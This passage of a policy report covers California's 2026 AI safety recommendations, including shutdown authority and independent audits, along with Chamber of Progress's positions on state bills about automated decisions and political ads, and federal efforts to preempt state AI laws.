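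On September 18, 2026, Newsom responded with an executive order. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reported that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. He told state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16, covering outside evaluation of models, independent checks on safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch". The order did not itself require companies to build a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

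Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two laws he had recently signed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire an auditor, since Newsom's office presented mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal in November.

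That proposal came in a set of recommendations published on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

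Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters article, gives more detail. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents instead of 15 days. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a Senate hearing that auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies that hire them.

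These recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly. He says in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that he wants standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority written into law.

The recommendations would go further than SB 1047. The state could order a model shut down when a company refuses to act, whereas SB 1047 would have required only that developers be able to shut down their models. The state would also set minimum standards for safety protocols, which SB 1047 left developers to write themselves. The auditing nonprofit AVERI welcomed a proposal to treat a company as a large developer if it spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. That would revive the 2024 objection about startups, since a well-funded young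 company can spend heavily before it earns much.

Chamber of Progress' position on SB 813, the executive order and the November recommendations is unclear. Many of its 2024 arguments would apply more strongly to the recommendations than they did to SB 53.

The state is also testing developer liability under existing law. In the week of the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks its agents carried out. Wiener had argued in 2024 that existing law already exposed developers to broad liability, and the case may show whether he was right.

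### Did AI companies leave?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. To test fairly the prediction that regulation would drive them out, researchers would need to repeat that count now and look at where companies are hiring, investing and starting up.

The November CalMatters article is much weaker evidence. It still describes California as home to some of the largest AI companies in the world, so a general departure of the biggest companies looks unlikely. But a company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and build its next office in Texas, and a founder who chose another state from the start would not be counted as leaving.

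Eleven months is also a short time, and SB 53 is a weak test because it has no audits, no ban on risky releases and no penalties that grow with the cost of training. Even the CTA's 2025 warning that SB 53 would drive innovation out of California concerned the audit requirement, which the Legislature then dropped. If companies have stayed under SB 53, that is evidence against the claim that any regulation of frontier models would push them out, but it does little to show what SB 1047 would have done. The November recommendations would be a closer test, because they include outside audits and a shutdown duty.

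## What has the group said about other AI bills and about federal rules?

Chamber of Progress opposed two California bills on automated decision systems, software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and credit. It supported a third bill, on AI in political advertising. All three concerned how people use AI, so the group's positions on them show how it applies its own advice to regulate harmful uses instead of model development. It has said much less about federal rules and has no known statement on the attempts by Congress and President Trump to block state AI laws, though it may have made one.

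### Political advertising

AB 2355, by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, required political advertisements to disclose AI-generated media. Chamber of Progress (2024) endorsed it on August 8, 2024, twenty days before it announced the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047.

The announcement contains Singleton's only known comment in favor of an AI bill. He said the bill had "the makings of model AI legislation that other states could learn from". He also gave his reasons, which he never did for SB 1047. He said candidates were using AI in creative ways to reach voters, but voters needed protection from AI-generated misinformation, and a disclosure rule addressed the misinformation while still allowing the creative uses.

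Newsom signed AB 2355 that September. The bill puts the duty on the political committees behind the ads, which fits the group's view that rules should target users. It also requires little of the technology companies that fund the group. AB 2355 is the only California bill on deepfakes or other AI-generated content on which the group's position is clear.

### AB 2930

AB 2930, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was much more demanding. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software contributes to unlawful discrimination by race, sex, age or another protected trait. One example legislators considered was an experimental Amazon hiring tool that rated job applicants and turned out to disfavor women. Amazon is one of Chamber of Progress's partners.

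The bill covered both developers and "deployers", the employers, lenders, landlords and others that use the software. The version of June 2024, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), had these main duties:

- Developers had to assess a tool for discrimination before offering it to customers, and every year afterwards. Deployers had to do the same before using it, unless they used an already assessed tool unmodified and as intended.
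- If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, nobody could offer or use the tool until they had reduced the risk.
- Deployers had to tell people that software was helping to decide about them, explain the result and let them correct wrong data.
- If the software alone made the decision, people could ask for an alternative process, where that was technically feasible.

A violation involving discrimination could cost $25,000. Deployers with fewer than 55 employees were exempt from some duties unless their tools had affected at least 1,000 people in the previous year.

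Chamber of Progress and 20 other organizations opposed the original version of AB 2930 in April. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber signed their letter, CCIA's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2024). The groups said they shared the goal of reducing bias, but that the bill covered every industry and too many low-risk uses. They also wanted only the attorney general to enforce it.

The signatories gave the example of a business that uses calendar software to see whether it can offer someone an appointment. This is unconvincing because, by their own account, the bill covered only tools specifically developed, marketed or modified to make important decisions or be a controlling factor in them. Their emergency room example was better. Hospitals use software to decide which patients to treat first, and the signatories feared that staff would have to interrupt urgent care to notify people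 and let them opt out.

The signatories also argued that discrimination by software was already illegal, and that the bill's phrase "unjustified differential treatment" would create a second, vaguer standard. Google made the same point separately and asked for the word "unlawful" instead. Bauer-Kahan accepted that change and exempted the assessments from public-records requests, which the signatories had also demanded.

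Supporters such as Consumer Reports and the Greenlining Institute answered that companies should test these tools before using them on the public. They cited models that were twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Chamber of Progress is missing from the committee's July list of AB 2930's opponents. The amendments may have satisfied it, but CalChamber is missing too, and both groups opposed the successor bill a year later. ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are on the list, so opposing the bill didn't necessarily mean indifference to discrimination. The bill died without a Senate floor vote.

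### AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. The bill would have required developers to evaluate how their systems performed and hire outside auditors. It would also have given people the right to opt out before a decision and 30 business days to appeal afterwards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists Chamber of Progress among the opponents in July 2025, along with hospitals, insurers and the University of California.

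CalChamber's April 2025 letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems*, makes the fullest case against the bill. Chamber of Progress did not sign it, so its own reasons for opposing the bill are uncertain.

CalChamber's coalition described a factory where cameras stop the machinery when a worker enters without a helmet, and asked how the factory could first offer that worker an opt-out. It also feared that the few existing auditors would charge inflated fees. Its complaint about scope was stronger than in 2024, because AB 1018 covered software that only helped a person decide.

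The union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored the bill. They cited lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. They also said the bill "regulates the misuse of automated systems", a description that Chamber of Progress might have used in 2024.

Bauer-Kahan conceded a good deal in July 2025:

| CalChamber coalition's objection | Amendment she agreed to |
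|---|---|
| Opt-outs are unworkable | No right to opt out |
| Individual notices before each decision are unworkable | A general notice is enough |
| Audits are expensive and auditors are scarce | Developer audits wait until 2030, and deployers need none |
| Too many agencies can sue | Fewer local prosecutors can enforce the bill |

This wasn't enough to pass AB 1018. CalMatters' *AB 1018* shows the bill awaiting a final Senate vote on August 30, 2026, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead because the Senate did not pass it by the end-of-session deadline. It is unclear whether Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill by then. Neither AB 1018 nor AB 2930 became law, so no court has ruled on them.

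### Did the group follow its own advice?

Less than a month after Todd O'Boyle complained that SB 1047 ignored "problematic applications", the group opposed a bill about exactly that.

A group can, without hypocrisy, favor rules on harmful uses and still think a particular bill is too broad. The signatories asked Bauer-Kahan to focus on high-risk uses and offered to negotiate. AB 2930 also put duties on developers, and the signatories objected that a developer may not know how a customer will modify or use its tool. O'Boyle made a similar complaint about fine-tuning in SB 1047.

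But they objected to the duties on deployers too, and their claim that existing law was enough has two weaknesses. First, people who don't know that software rejected them can hardly sue over it, and the bill's notices would have told them. Second, CalChamber itself pointed out in 2025 that the Unruh Act, California's main civil-rights law for businesses and their customers, usually requires intentional discrimination. Software can put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. (California's employment law is broader and also covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group.)

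The group's support for AB 2355 counts only slightly in its favor, because the bill cost its partners little. The group opposed AB 2930 and AB 1018, which were harder tests because they would have imposed real costs on companies that build and use AI.

Three bills are a small sample, but they suggest that Chamber of Progress accepts disclosure rules for users and penalties for people who do harm, but resists making businesses check for harm in advance, whether they build the AI or only use it. That position is coherent but much narrower than "regulate uses, not models". The group's advice would have been more credible if it had offered a concrete alternative. CalChamber says it offered in 2024 to sponsor a bill confirming that existing discrimination law covers algorithms, but there is no known similar offer from Chamber of Progress.

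Nothing connects Singleton personally to either automated-decision bill, and none of the nine appearances that CalMatters displays concerned automated decisions or deepfakes.

### The patchwork argument

Technology companies often object to a "patchwork" of laws that differ from place to place. The AB 2930 letter made this argument about local rules within California. It noted that the state has 482 municipalities in 58 counties, and warned that a system could be legal in one city and blocked in the next. It argued that the bill should preempt local rules, and that such questions should be decided "if not at the federal level, at a state one".

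By signing the coalition letter, Chamber of Progress accepted statewide rules as a second-best option when there are no federal ones. This is the closest the group has come to a known position on who should regulate AI, although a coalition letter is a rough guide to what any one member thinks. Legislators later met the coalition's demand as it applied to frontier models. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the final amendments to SB 53 preempted local regulation of those models, but the group still opposed the bill.

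At the national level, the argument is about states instead of cities. TechNet, whose members are technology executives, said in December 2025 that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". But companies don't have to comply with a bill until it passes, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) counted around 100 measures that 38 states had adopted or enacted. That is about a tenth of TechNet's figure, though still a lot for a company operating nationwide to follow.

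The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that the patchwork of state laws hurts small businesses most. It cited a survey in which 25 percent of small-business owners said they were avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. That figure does not isolate the effect of differing state laws, since an owner could worry just as much about a single national law. The survey also found that a majority feared higher compliance and litigation costs from other states' laws. This finding is more relevant, but it measures owners' worries rather than their actual costs.

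States also copy one another, so the patchwork is less varied than one would expect from the number of laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that AB 2930 contained many provisions of Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Singleton assumed the same process when he hoped other states would learn from AB 2355.

### How far the frontier laws differ

New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating frontier developers, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as California does. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Illinois law, SB 315, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state,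 according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The three laws' deadlines and audit rules differ, but none requires something that another forbids. A developer covered by all three could report every incident within 72 hours and hire an auditor to satisfy Illinois. The extra cost would be mostly paperwork, legal advice and the audit itself, and only very large companies would face all of it.

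The better objection is that when laws add up in this way, the strictest state sets the practical standard for everyone. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but any large California developer that the Illinois law covers will need one anyway. A company might reasonably prefer that Congress decide for the whole country.

### Federal attempts to block state laws

Congress has not made that choice, but some Republicans have tried to stop the states from making it. In 2025 they proposed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A second attempt also failed. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) describes how House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill that November.

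Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. A president cannot cancel a state law himself, so the order directs the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). A new task force is to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department is to withhold broadband funding from states whose laws it considers onerous. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group ARI, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" (MacKenzie, *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*).

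Critics also objected to the timing. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* notes that the administration was attacking state laws well before any durable federal framework existed. The Progressive Caucus made the same argument about preemption in Congress, and listed harms that states were already trying to address, including deepfakes, inaccurate facial recognition and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote in *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025) that withholding broadband money would punish communities for wanting reasonable safeguards.

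In January 2026, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) made a more moderate proposal. It asked Congress to preempt only certain state laws, and only for a limited period while Congress wrote national rules. This partly answers the critics, but states would still immediately lose the protections in those laws in return for federal rules that might never come.

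The U.S. Chamber supported the moratorium and TechNet welcomed the executive order, but both are separate from Chamber of Progress, and their positions don't show that it agreed. R Street signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047 with Chamber of Progress, but that letter concerned one California bill. Chamber of Progress's incentives don't settle the matter either, because its corporate partners might welcome fewer state laws, while a group that presents itself as center-left has reason to keep its distance from a Trump order.

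A national rule would not necessarily be less strict than the state laws it replaced. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece from August, describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. SB 53 does not require this. According to the piece, the fight over preemption could stop federal legislation from passing, which would leave the states' laws in place.
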